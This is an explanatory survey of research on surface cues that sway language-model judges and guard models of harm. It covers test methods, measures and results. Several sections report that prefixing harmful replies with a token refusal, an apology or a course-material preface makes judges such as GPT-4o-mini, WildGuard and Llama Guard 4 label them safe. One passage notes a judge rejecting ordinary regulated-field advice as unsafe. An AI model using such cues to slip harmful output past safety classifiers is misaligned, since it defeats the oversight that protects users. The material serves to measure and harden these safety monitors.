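# Surface cues that sway language-model judges of harm and ethics

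## What a language-model judge does and what counts as a surface cue

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares pieces of text, usually the replies of another language model. Companies and researchers use such judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Some judges assess usefulness or factual accuracy. Others give harm ratings, which assess whether a reply is unsafe or how unsafe it is, or ethical-quality ratings, which score or compare how morally good a reply, an action or a piece of moral reasoning is. Harm and ethical-quality ratings are used in safety benchmarks, content filters and the training of new models. These ratings can be swayed by surface cues, which are features that have no bearing on harm or ethics, such as an apology before a dangerous answer.

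In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) instructed eleven models to read a user's request and two replies, then answer "Output (a)", "Output (b)" or "Tie", depending on which reply was safer. The instructions included two worked examples, both about a user who asks why it is important for global elites to control populations. In the first, reply (a) lists reasons the elites might have, and reply (b) calls population control unethical and oppressive. The right answer is (b), because it condemns the practice outright while (a) suggests it may have merit. The second example pairs the same list of reasons with a wordier version, and the right answer is a tie. The instructions don't otherwise define "safer".

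### Kinds of judge

A judge can compare two replies side by side or grade one reply alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of chat models as judges, and it describes the drawbacks of each method. In paired grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems being compared. Single-reply grading avoids this, but it can miss subtle differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes. Giving the judge a reference answer helps where one exists, as in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. They also found that some judges favoured replies because of their position in the prompt or their length, and suspected that some favoured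 their own output.

The 80% figure is for general chat. On harm, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured 62 to 71% agreement between their judges and trained annotators, and on self-harm no single judge reached 60%.

Judges also differ in how they are built. The simplest is a general chat model with instructions in its prompt, and a developer can change its criteria by editing that prompt. A guard model is trained specifically to label content safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical guard model, trained on more than 1.19 million examples to classify requests and replies as safe, controversial or unsafe under a written policy. The policy's categories include violence, self-harm and a broad category of "unethical acts", so a guard model can give moral verdicts as well as safety ones.

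Some guard models return scores instead of a written verdict. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads a conversation once and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. The operator decides how high a number must be before a human reviewer sees the conversation. At default settings, the prompted general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched Iris on harmful requests (88.5% against 88.8% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms). But when each model could flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6%, because reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

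Guard models can be trained on the verdicts of prompted judges, though. A jury of prompted language models, whose verdicts the makers combined, labelled 60,361 of Iris's training records. In a sample, the jury matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. If the same cue swayed the jury's models, Iris could have learned that bias from their labels.

A reward model, finally, gives a reply a single number, and that number serves as the training signal for another model.

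### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts become published safety scores. In its system card for GPT-5, the safety report on that model, OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to check whether replies broke company policy. Others affect how live requests are handled. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists blocking, routing, logging, escalation and further review as actions a guard model can trigger when it reads a request before the main model answers. Iris works on conversations after they have been stored.

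Verdicts can also be used to train other models, a practice called AI feedback. The best-known early case is *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic researchers showed a model two replies to a provocative request, asked which was less harmful under a written principle, and used 182,831 such comparisons in place of human harm labels to train a reward model. One judge may do several of these jobs. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard both as a live filter and as a feedback signal in training. A cue that caused errors in both roles would affect what users see today and what the next model learns to write.

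Language-model judges have become common in text-generation research. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from four conferences. Fewer than 1% used a language-model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) reports a similar gap in research on measuring models' uncertainty, where 14 of 61 papers with an automated judge validated it against human judgements. Yang and colleagues add that in dialogue research, judges emphasise criteria such as non-toxicity more than human raters do. Safety may therefore be among the areas most likely to lack a human check.

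### Quality, cue and error

To say that a cue has biased a judge, one has to separate what the judge ought to track from what it ought to ignore. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, do this with a short formula. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of replies R and a context C, which covers whatever else surrounds the judgment. Let Q stand for the qualities of the replies that bear on the task. An ideal verdict depends on those alone:

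J(I, R, C) = f(Q)

Real replies also have attributes Z that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length or formatting, and the context can contain irrelevant remarks too. The actual verdict therefore has the form

J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

The judge is biased when changing Z or C systematically shifts the verdict while Q stays the same. Random variation between runs on identical input, which some judges show, does not count as bias.

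In one of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test items, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real (the conspiracy theory that aircraft secretly spray the population), and a model supplies them. The researchers made a second version by putting "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" in front of the same tweets. The misinformation is identical, so Q, understood as the harm in the tweets, stays the same and only Z changes. A judge that calls the second version safer is responding to the apology, which is a surface cue. Two versions of a text that differ only in the cue under test form a counterfactual pair. When training their guard model, the Qwen Team instead kept the surface similar and changed the substance. They paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the model would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

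A judge can also be wrong when no surface cue is involved. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two replies, similar in style, that put the square root of 36 at 6 and at 7, each with a short explanation. A judge that prefers 7 has misread Q. They call this judgment error and object to earlier benchmarks that counted such cases as bias, because that confuses what a judge is unable to work out with what it tends to favour. The distinction matters for fixing a judge, because removing surface cues from its input will not help if it cannot do the arithmetic. Their own measure counts only verdicts that were right before the cue was added.

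The boundary between ignorance and a reaction to style is not perfectly sharp. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded an elementary maths problem that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was grading misled it. That error was not due to ignorance, but it was not clearly a reaction to style either. The two failures probably also mix in practice, because a judge that cannot tell whether a claim is true has little to go on except how the claim sounds.

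### When tone is part of the ethics

All of this assumes that someone can say what belongs in Q. That is easy in arithmetic, where a reply's tone has no bearing on whether 0.9 is greater than 0.11, but it is often hard in ethics. Suppose a woman writes that her father died last week and asks how to cancel his phone contract. Two replies give the same correct steps, and one of them opens with a sentence of condolence. The condolence is irrelevant to which reply is more dangerous, but it may be most of what determines which reply treats her better. Hedging is similarly ambiguous. "The evidence on this is mixed" can dodge the question or accurately describe the evidence, and a judge that rewards the accurate description is rewarding honesty.

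Some developers' standards explicitly include manner in the criterion. Under one principle in *Constitutional AI*, the judge is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, so a judge that favours politeness is following its instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts some cautious-sounding habits as faults, including needless warnings and disclaimers, moralising when nobody asked for ethical guidance, and preachy or condescending wording. A disclaimer that one judge treats as a merit can therefore be a defect under another standard. The document also faults a model for misidentifying a request as harmful on the basis of "superficial features".

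In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judge models read one reply at a time and answered six separate yes-or-no questions about it, covering safety, refusal, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most replies about advice in regulated fields such as finance unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all. The judges disagreed about what "safe" means, so controlling for wording would not settle the disagreement.

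The same study shows how easily a change meant to affect only style can also change substance. To test consistency, Vishnubhotla and colleagues rewrote replies in ways meant to preserve the meaning, but one of the rewrites made the reply's endorsement stronger or weaker. For a person deciding whether to take out a loan, a firm recommendation and a lukewarm one are arguably different advice. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant treat an invented citation in the chemtrail tweets as irrelevant to safety, but a fake source might make the tweets more persuasive and so more harmful. And "I cannot respond to this" is false when a full response directly follows it, so a judge of honesty should mark it down.

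### A working rule

A feature should be treated as a surface cue only relative to a stated criterion. Whoever builds the judge writes the criterion first, then asks of each feature whether changing it alone should change the verdict. Features that should change the verdict belong in the rubric (the written criteria that the judge applies), preferably with some indication of how much each should count. Any systematic effect from the other features is bias.

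Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLJ Cards* using measurement theory, the study of how to turn abstract concepts into scores. A broad concept such as harm needs a specific definition before scores can be valid, because validity depends on whether the scores can be interpreted in terms of that definition. They observe that safety assessments often reduce complex notions of harm to a binary judgement.

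Leaving the criterion loose has measurable effects. Before comparing models on public safety benchmarks, Ovalle and colleagues set aside about 16% of the items because two judge models agreed that the original labels conflicted with the Iris policy. Those labels may have been correct under each benchmark's own policy. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, the annotators had a detailed rubric that the judges never saw. The researchers also encouraged annotators to pick the higher-quality reply when two were equally safe, while the judges' instructions called for a tie. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between people and judges in that study.

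The table lists the cues that researchers have the most reason to test. Several of the examples come from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant or from Zhou and colleagues. Most of the cues appear in the reply, but reported approval is in the context, and resemblance depends on which model is judging.

| Cue | Example | Criterion that would make it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Apology or refusal phrase | "I'm sorry", then the requested tweets in full | Honesty, since the refusal is false |
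| Disclaimer | "Consult a professional", after unchanged advice | A duty to warn |
| Politeness, warmth or emotional tone | The same instructions with condolences added | Care for the person |
| Length | The same ten tweets in more words | Clarity |
| Hedging | "The evidence is mixed" | Honesty about uncertainty |
| Confident justification | "Undoubtedly", before a wrong answer | Soundness, if the reasons hold up |
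| Citation | An invented source for a conspiracy theory | Accuracy of sources |
| Reported approval | A note that 90% of people prefer the second reply | Fit with public opinion |
| Resemblance to the judge's own writing | A reply from the same model as the judge | None in ordinary use |

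## How to test whether a cue changes the verdict

A single changed verdict proves little, because some judges give different verdicts on the same text. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran their comparisons at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness, and three of their eleven judges still gave results that differed by 3.1 to 5.7% between runs. To show that a cue matters, a tester has to find that verdicts change more often with the cue than without it, and mostly in one direction.

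Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a compact test of this kind on harm ratings. (They are a different team from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, whose formula for bias appears above.) They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to make models break their safety rules. Half of the replies were harmful and half were refusals. Eight judges graded them with and without short added passages, and the whole experiment cost less than $10. With a few additions from other studies, the procedure is as follows:

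1. Write down the criterion. The main rubric in *Style Over Substance* defines an unsafe reply as one with "operationally useful content" that advances the harmful request, so a reply that refuses and then gives the instructions is unsafe.
2. Make counterfactual pairs, changing only the cue.
3. Check that the substance is the same in both versions. People should do at least part of this check, without knowing which verdicts changed.
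4. Measure the noise floor by grading the original version several times.
5. Grade both versions with the same prompt and settings. If the judge compares two replies, show each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first or second position cancels out.
6. Count the changes in each direction and test whether chance could explain the imbalance.
7. Report the size of the effect with an interval, beside the noise floor.

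### Adding fixed text or rewriting the reply

The simplest way to make a pair of original and altered replies is to add the same passage before or after every reply. Zhou, Ye and colleagues wrote nine such passages, which they call wrappers. They used a program to confirm that all 2,700 altered versions contained the original reply, byte for byte, so any harmful content in the original was also in the altered version.

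Objections remain because some of the passages make a claim of their own. One is a false refusal, like the one in front of the chemtrail tweets. Another is a preface saying that the material is for a university course, which might change what the message means. The researchers therefore reported these passages separately from ones that add only tone, such as a disclaimer. Their refusal passage also says that what follows is hypothetical, so the test can't show whether the refusal or the hypothetical framing changes the verdict. Separating the two effects would take one version with only the refusal and another with only the hypothetical framing.

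To test a feature that runs through a whole reply, such as an angry tone or wordiness, researchers have to rewrite the reply instead of using fixed text, and they usually have another model do it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a set of twelve bias tests called CALM largely in this way. They had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite answers to make them longer, or to make them cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep the conclusion. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran nine of these tests on newer judges. Their paper includes an angry answer to a question about the price of two cars, which opens "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and arrives at the correct total of $160. Although the total is still correct, the answer is now insulting, so a judge told to reward helpfulness has some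 reason to mark it down.

Lukassen and colleagues found a sign that this problem is widespread. In the tone test, differences between prompts, rather than between judges, accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict, while others changed almost none. Either the items whose verdicts changed are hard for any model, or their rewrites changed more than the tone. The researchers couldn't determine which because they had no human ratings of the same items.

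A rewrite can also introduce the rewriter's style. CALM used GPT-4-Turbo as its rewriter and as one of its judges, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used Command R, one of their judges, to lengthen replies. If a judge favors or penalizes its own phrasing, the test mixes the effect of that phrasing with the effect of the cue. A sensible control is to have the same model paraphrase the original without adding the cue and use that paraphrase as the baseline.

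Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control when they tested notes about identity. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and seven ordinary language-model judges. Some prompts included a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black", and others included a neutral note that the assistant was a software engineer. Among the typed models, the identity notes changed a median of 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and the neutral note changed 4. Without the neutral note, the effect of adding any note could have been mistaken for prejudice.

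Human checks are useful even when the added text is fixed. In *Style Over Substance*, two annotators looked at 145 items and found the substance unchanged in all of them. They confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90 of 100 changed verdicts. The other ten were errors in the benchmark, which had labelled replies as refusals although they contained usable harmful instructions. The check was fairly limited, since one annotator was an author and the other saw only 40 of the items.

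### One result worked through

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly called 291 of the 300 harmful replies unsafe. Zhou, Ye and colleagues then put a token refusal in front of each reply, followed by the remark that what came next was purely hypothetical. The judge now called 58 of those 291 replies safe. The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that change once the cue is present:

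flip rate = 58 / 291 = 19.9%

This figure excludes the nine replies that the judge had missed at the start, because they could not become new errors. They do count when comparing the directions of change, because two of them moved from safe to unsafe, while 58 other replies moved from unsafe to safe. If the verdicts were changing at random, moves in the two directions should be about equally common. McNemar's test gives the probability that 60 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 58 to 2, which is about 3 in 10¹⁵.

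Testing many cues requires a correction for false alarms. If nine cues have no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. The researchers used a stricter threshold to account for this, and the refusal result easily met it.

A bootstrap with 5,000 draws gave a 95% interval of 15.0 to 24.0% for the flip rate. Each draw sampled replies at random from the set, with repeats, and the rate was recalculated each time. If each reply appears in several versions, those versions should stay together in the draw, as in the analysis by Lukassen and colleagues. Versions of one reply tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

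When GPT-4o-mini graded each original reply three times, its verdicts disagreed on 0.5% of replies, which is the noise floor. With the refusal, the judge was less consistent, and its three verdicts disagreed on 10.0% of replies. But most of the effect was systematic. Taking the majority of three gradings only lowered the flip rate to 18.2%, and 14.4% of replies changed to safe in all three.

The same refusal produced a flip rate of 3.5% in DeepSeek-Chat. Those flips could all be noise, because DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor was 4.8%. Against GPT-4o-mini's noise floor, the same rate would look like a small but real effect. Comparing 3.5% with 4.8% is slightly too strict, because three gradings have more chances to disagree than the two compared in a flip. For yes-or-no verdicts, 4.8% disagreement among three gradings is equivalent to 3.2% between any two. A flip rate of 3.5% is still too close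 to that to be evidence of an effect. It isn't evidence of robustness either, because the noise could hide a small effect.

### Measures for other kinds of judgment

The flip rate suits judges that label one reply at a time. For paired comparisons, Zhou, Huang and colleagues use the bias sensitivity rate in their test set, JudgeBiasBench. Each pair has a known better reply, and the rate is

BSR = (pairs right before the cue and wrong after it) / (pairs right before the cue)

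The BSR formula doesn't account for noise or for verdicts that improve. Across all twelve biases in the set, Claude-3.7-Sonnet had a BSR of 10.2%. It went from right to wrong on 384 pairs but from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of only 93 correct verdicts out of 4,504, or about 2 percentage points of accuracy. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much clearer sign of harm. Published results should include both counts.

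Ye and colleagues take a different approach. Their robustness rate (RR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is present, whether they were right or wrong. Their consistency rate (CR) is the share that stay the same when the judge simply sees the original again. GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.846 in the test with fake citations, which seems to show that a citation changed 15% of its verdicts. But its consistency rate on that kind of data was 0.856, so about 14% would have changed anyway. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other and call the result the excess:

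excess = CR − RR

For GPT-4-Turbo this gives 0.01, or one verdict in 100. (The figure is approximate, because the consistency rate covers more items than the citation test did.)

The excess can slightly underestimate a cue's effect when the judge is erratic. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and a cue alone changes 20. Chance will undo about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80, so the tester sees 26 changes. Subtracting the 10 expected by chance leaves an excess of 16, which is 4 less than the cue's real effect. In general, if the cue changes a share q of verdicts independently of chance, the excess is q(2CR − 1), which is never more than q.

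Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant use two further tests. In the near-identical-pair test, the judge compares a reply with a copy that has the cue added, and the right answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of wins for the copy with the cue minus the percentage for the plain reply, so it runs from −100 to 100. The win-rate-shift test uses pairs of replies from two models. The researchers add the cue to every reply from one model and measure how much that model's win rate changes. They repeat this with the other model and average the two changes.

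Near-identical pairs can reveal a weak preference, because the judge has little else to go on. Measuring the shift in win rates on real pairs is closer to ordinary use and shows whether the cue could change which model looks safer. Neither test reliably predicts the result of the other. For example, GPT-4o had no net preference for either position when the replies were near-identical, but on real pairs its preference for the second position shifted win rates by 15 points.

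| Measure | Suitable for | What a score near zero can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Labels on single replies | Wrong verdicts that became right |
| Bias sensitivity rate | Pairs with a known better reply | Dislike of the cue, if only the worse reply has it |
| Net win rate on near-identical pairs | Comparisons that allow a tie | A judge that picks each version equally often instead of calling a tie |
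| Win-rate shift | Comparisons between two models | Changed verdicts that cancel out |
| Excess | Any judge that can grade an item twice | Part of the effect, if the judge is erratic |

Some judges return numbers, and a cue can move the number without changing the verdict. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, including those for tone and citations, the median typed model shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts while keeping the same verdict. Such shifts would matter if the number were a training signal. For reward models, Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore also report the average score gap between the better and the worse reply. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the cues reduced the gap from 8.23 to 5.76.

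An effect can also be real but too small to matter. Lukassen and colleagues ran 88 combinations of typed model and test, and 81 had a statistically significant excess, partly because most of these models almost never change a verdict by chance. The researchers called an effect a bias only if the whole interval lay above 5 verdicts in 100, and only 43 combinations met that standard. The 5% threshold is a judgement call, and a filter that handles millions of requests may need a lower one.

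### Attraction and aversion

A cue can bias a judge for or against a reply, and a test may detect only one of these effects, depending on which reply the tester adds the cue to. Suppose a judge is biased against replies with citations. Adding a fake citation to the worse of two replies will make the judge pick the better one more often, while adding it to the better reply will lead to more mistakes. A tester who tries only the first placement will conclude that the judge is sound, or even that citations help it.

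Lukassen and colleagues tested five language-model judges from 2026 by adding an invented citation to either the worse or the better reply. Median accuracy was 67% with no citation, 89% with a citation on the worse reply, and 31% with one on the better reply. The rise to 89% came from the judges' reaction to the citation, not from a better assessment of the replies. Some of the citations were implausible, so some distrust may have been reasonable, but testing citations only on the worse reply would have made that distrust look like accuracy.

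JudgeBiasBench places most of its cues only where they favour the worse reply. Zhou, Huang and colleagues started from pairs of replies that people had ranked. For cues in the text itself, such as length, confidence, citations and emotional tone, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote both replies, removing the cue from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Notes that claim majority support also favour the worse reply. The exceptions are notes about gender and race, which go on the better reply to test whether the judge penalises it. For the other cues, a low bias sensitivity rate shows that the judge is not strongly attracted to the cue, but the judge may still be averse to it.

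The filtering may also hide some attraction to the cue. After the rewriting, a second model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, ranked the text-cue and identity pairs again, and the researchers dropped any pair on which it disagreed with the original human ranking. This removes pairs whose quality changed. But if the cue also sways Gemini-2.5-Pro, the filter removes the pairs on which the cue is most persuasive.

CALM's robustness rate counts a change in either direction, so it can detect a judge's aversion to a cue even when the cue is on the worse reply, but it doesn't show which way the judge moved. Ye and colleagues put emotional tone on each reply in turn. For citations and claimed majorities, they don't specify which reply gets the cue, and their examples put it on the worse one. CALM and JudgeBiasBench can therefore seem to contradict each other when both are right. For example, a judge that penalizes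 emotional language could do badly on CALM's tone test and well on JudgeBiasBench's.

The same problem exists when a judge labels single replies. Zhou, Ye and colleagues added a moralising ending to harmful replies and tested Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta. The flip rate was zero because no reply changed from unsafe to safe, but the guard now labelled 16 harmful replies unsafe that it had missed before. This may be an improvement, but it could also mean that the guard treats moralising as a sign of danger, in which case the same ending might cause false alarms on harmless replies. Testing harmless replies with that ending would show whether it does.

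For paired comparisons, researchers can add the cue to each reply in turn and report how much more or less often the judge picks a reply when it has the cue. For harm labels, they can add the cue to both harmful and harmless replies.

### Searching for cues nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to think of the cue first. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new cues. The system starts with seven known biases and a stronger "teacher" model, which rewrites the worse reply in each pair to show one of them. The judge under test picks a reply and explains its choice. When the choice is wrong, the system prompts the judge to explain its faulty reasoning further, and the teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases that might account for the errors. The teacher then adds each proposed bias to the worse replies in JudgeBench, a separate test set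 with objectively correct answers. The system adds a bias to the list if it raises the judge's error rate, and it repeats the whole cycle up to four times.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open models, including preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. Ten biases found in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, also misled much larger models. On a test set built from these ten biases, GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. The researchers kept only pairs that had already fooled another judge, Qwen3-32B, in both orders, so this is not an ordinary error rate.

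The list is better treated as a set of hypotheses. A bias qualifies if it raises the error rate at all, with no noise floor or confidence interval, so a cue with no real effect could be included by chance. The rewriting may also change more than the cue. Lai and colleagues checked whether length explained their results by cutting the rewritten replies back to about their original size. For the Llama model, the rewrites had raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and after the cut it was 27.9%. The researchers conclude that length isn't the main cause because some of the increase remained, but most of it had disappeared. Cutting a reply can also remove the cue, so this check can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the cue.

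The search also misses cues that count against a reply, because it adds cues only to the worse reply. It relies on judges' explanations of their decisions, which may leave out the cue that mattered. Ye and colleagues describe a judge that gave answers higher scores when its input showed they had been revised, yet its justifications stayed much the same and never mentioned the revision.

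## Refusal phrases, apologies and disclaimers in harm ratings

When a chat model declines a dangerous request, it usually apologises or says it can't help. Refusal phrases are therefore a good sign that a reply is safe, and a judge could score well on many test sets just by looking for them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used an automated search to find such patterns in RewardBench 2, a public set of preferred and rejected replies. In its safety subset, the odds that a reply was preferred were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. They didn't test a judge on this data, so the figure shows only that a judge could use this shortcut.

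The shortcut fails when a reply contains both a refusal and the harmful content. Models sometimes write such replies, and several studies have created them to see how judges respond.

### Apologies added to unchanged replies

The largest comparison of judges on this question is still Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025). Specialist safety annotators wrote 576 prompts, and five models supplied the replies, which the researchers grouped into 2,303 pairs. Half of the pairs (1,152) concerned child sexual abuse material. The rest covered sexually explicit content (484), toxicity (428), misinformation (131) and self-harm (108), so the averages are relatively uninformative about misinformation and self-harm. The eleven judges came from five model families, with larger and smaller models from each.

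The researchers put the same apology in front of each reply and ran the near-identical-pair and win-rate-shift tests described in the previous section. They repeated both tests with a closing offer of further help instead of the apology. The table gives results in percentage points, and positive numbers mean the judge favoured the added text.

| Judge | Apology: near-identical pairs | Apology: win-rate shift | Offer of help: near-identical pairs | Offer of help: win-rate shift |
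|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −17 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

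Nine of the eleven judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy, although the right answer was always a tie. The two exceptions, Command R Plus and Command R, are made by Cohere, where the researchers work. Command R Plus recognised nearly all the ties. Command R preferred the copy without the apology, but it was bad at recognising ties in general. When the researchers changed only the order of near-identical replies, it favoured the second one by 36 points.

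Judges that weren't swayed by apologies were not necessarily accurate. Command R Plus agreed with the human annotators on only 62% of pairs, the joint lowest figure, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement (71%) despite a 66-point preference for apologies. Agreement with people can't reveal this bias if the safe replies in the test set are also the apologetic ones, because a judge that recognises only apologies will then give the same answers as one that recognises harm.

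The offer of help had much less effect, shifting win rates by at most 2 points. On near-identical pairs, the two judges that reacted most strongly favored the response without the offer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had two reasons to expect an effect. Psychologists have found a halo effect, in which a good impression in one area spreads to unrelated ones, and refusals in safety data often end by offering to help with something else. But the offer only tends to accompany a refusal, while the apology also stated one.

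### Why the effect shrinks on real pairs

GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the apology fell from 97 points on near-identical pairs to 15 on pairs from different models. A simple model of the judge explains most of the gap. Let *d* be how much safer reply A seems than reply B before anyone adds an apology, and let *b* be the extra credit that the judge gives for one. If the apology goes on A, the judge prefers A whenever *d* + *b* is above zero. The apology therefore changes the winner from B to A only when

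−*b* < *d* < 0

In a near-identical pair, *d* is zero, so even a tiny *b* can decide the verdict. A score of 97 shows that GPT-4 Turbo gave the apology some credit almost every time, but the credit may have been small. In a real pair, one reply may give instructions while the other declines, and a small credit won't close that gap. The win-rate shift depends on the size of *b* and on how many pairs are close, so the two tests can rank judges differently. Llama 3 8B had a weaker preference than Llama 3 70B on near-identical pairs (48 against 66) but twice the win-rate shift (12 against 6).

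A 15-point shift is still large, since repeating the comparisons with no apology changed win rates by 0.6 points at most. If GPT-4 Turbo judged two models equally safe, adding an apology to every reply from one of them could turn an even split into 65 to 35. Real models don't apologise before every reply, though, and they often apologise when they are refusing. A model that put an apology in front of one harmful reply in ten would probably gain only a point or two.

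### Which part of the phrase matters

Because the added text contained both an apology and a refusal, the experiment can't show which of them the judges rewarded. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, separated them in a test of WildGuard, an open guard model. They inserted phrases at the start of harmful replies and counted how many verdicts changed from harmful to unharmful:

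| Inserted phrase | Harmful replies newly marked unharmful |
|---|---|
| End of the refusal sentence, with no refusal in it | 0.0% |
| Shortest possible refusal | 4.6% |
| Apology alone | 7.1% |
| Complete refusal | 21.4% |
| Apology and complete refusal | 37.7% |

Both parts matter, and the effect grows as the refusal becomes more complete. The percentages understate the effect because they are out of all harmful replies, including those WildGuard had already missed. It caught only 67.4% before any change, so the last row gives a flip rate of 37.7 / 67.4, or about 56%. As a control, Feng and colleagues inserted three neutral sentences, including a fact about geography. WildGuard's verdict changed on only 0.7% of replies with any of the three.

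WildGuard was the most easily swayed of nine guard models. The other eight changed their verdicts on 4.9% to 21.7% of harmful replies in response to at least one of three refusal phrases, a looser count than the rate for a single phrase. On a second test set, Llama Guard 3 1B changed its verdict on 8.1% of replies when the refusal came at the start and 39.1% when it came at the end. A filter that stripped apologies only from the start of replies would miss the refusals at the end.

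Training data may explain the differences. All 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in WildGuard's training set are labeled "unharmful", so the model had no examples showing that a reply can refuse and still do harm. The data for GuardReasoner, another guard model, has only 114 harmful examples among 19,750 refusals. WildGuard and the smaller version of GuardReasoner were the two most affected guards. Aegis 2.0 adds 5,200 safe replies that also redirect the user or explain the danger, and two guards trained on its data reacted to refusals only slightly more than to neutral sentences.

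That pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A more direct test would train the same guard twice, once with harmful replies that contain refusals and once without them.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the guards misclassify these replies as refusals, using the five of the nine that label refusal separately from harm. When a phrase changed WildGuard's harm verdict, its refusal label also changed in 62% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard-8B. So when a phrase changed Qwen3Guard-8B's verdict to harmless, the guard usually still labelled the reply as complying with the harmful request.

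### Judges with explicit instructions

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant gave their judges no definition of safety beyond two examples. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues used a rubric to tell most of their judges to grade content and ignore tone, and the effects were generally much smaller. The table shows flip rates on harmful replies for six models under their standard settings. The "commentary" column gives the highest rate among four passages that add only tone, such as a disclaimer or a moralising ending. The next column gives the rate for a preface claiming the material is for a university course, and the last gives the rate for the token refusal.

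| Judge | Noise floor | Commentary | Course preface | Token refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The other two of the eight judges were GPT-4o-mini with a stricter rubric, which cut the token-refusal rate to 1.7%, and a simple keyword matcher. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, and the two judges whose verdicts did change had different weaknesses. The course preface changed one in eight of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts but hardly affected GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also a guard model, stayed within its noise floor throughout, so not all guard models share this weakness.

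Llama Guard 4's errors were also very stable, so running it several times and taking a majority vote would fix almost none of them. With the course preface, 34 of its 277 correct verdicts changed to safe, and for 11.9% of replies the verdict changed in all three repeat gradings.

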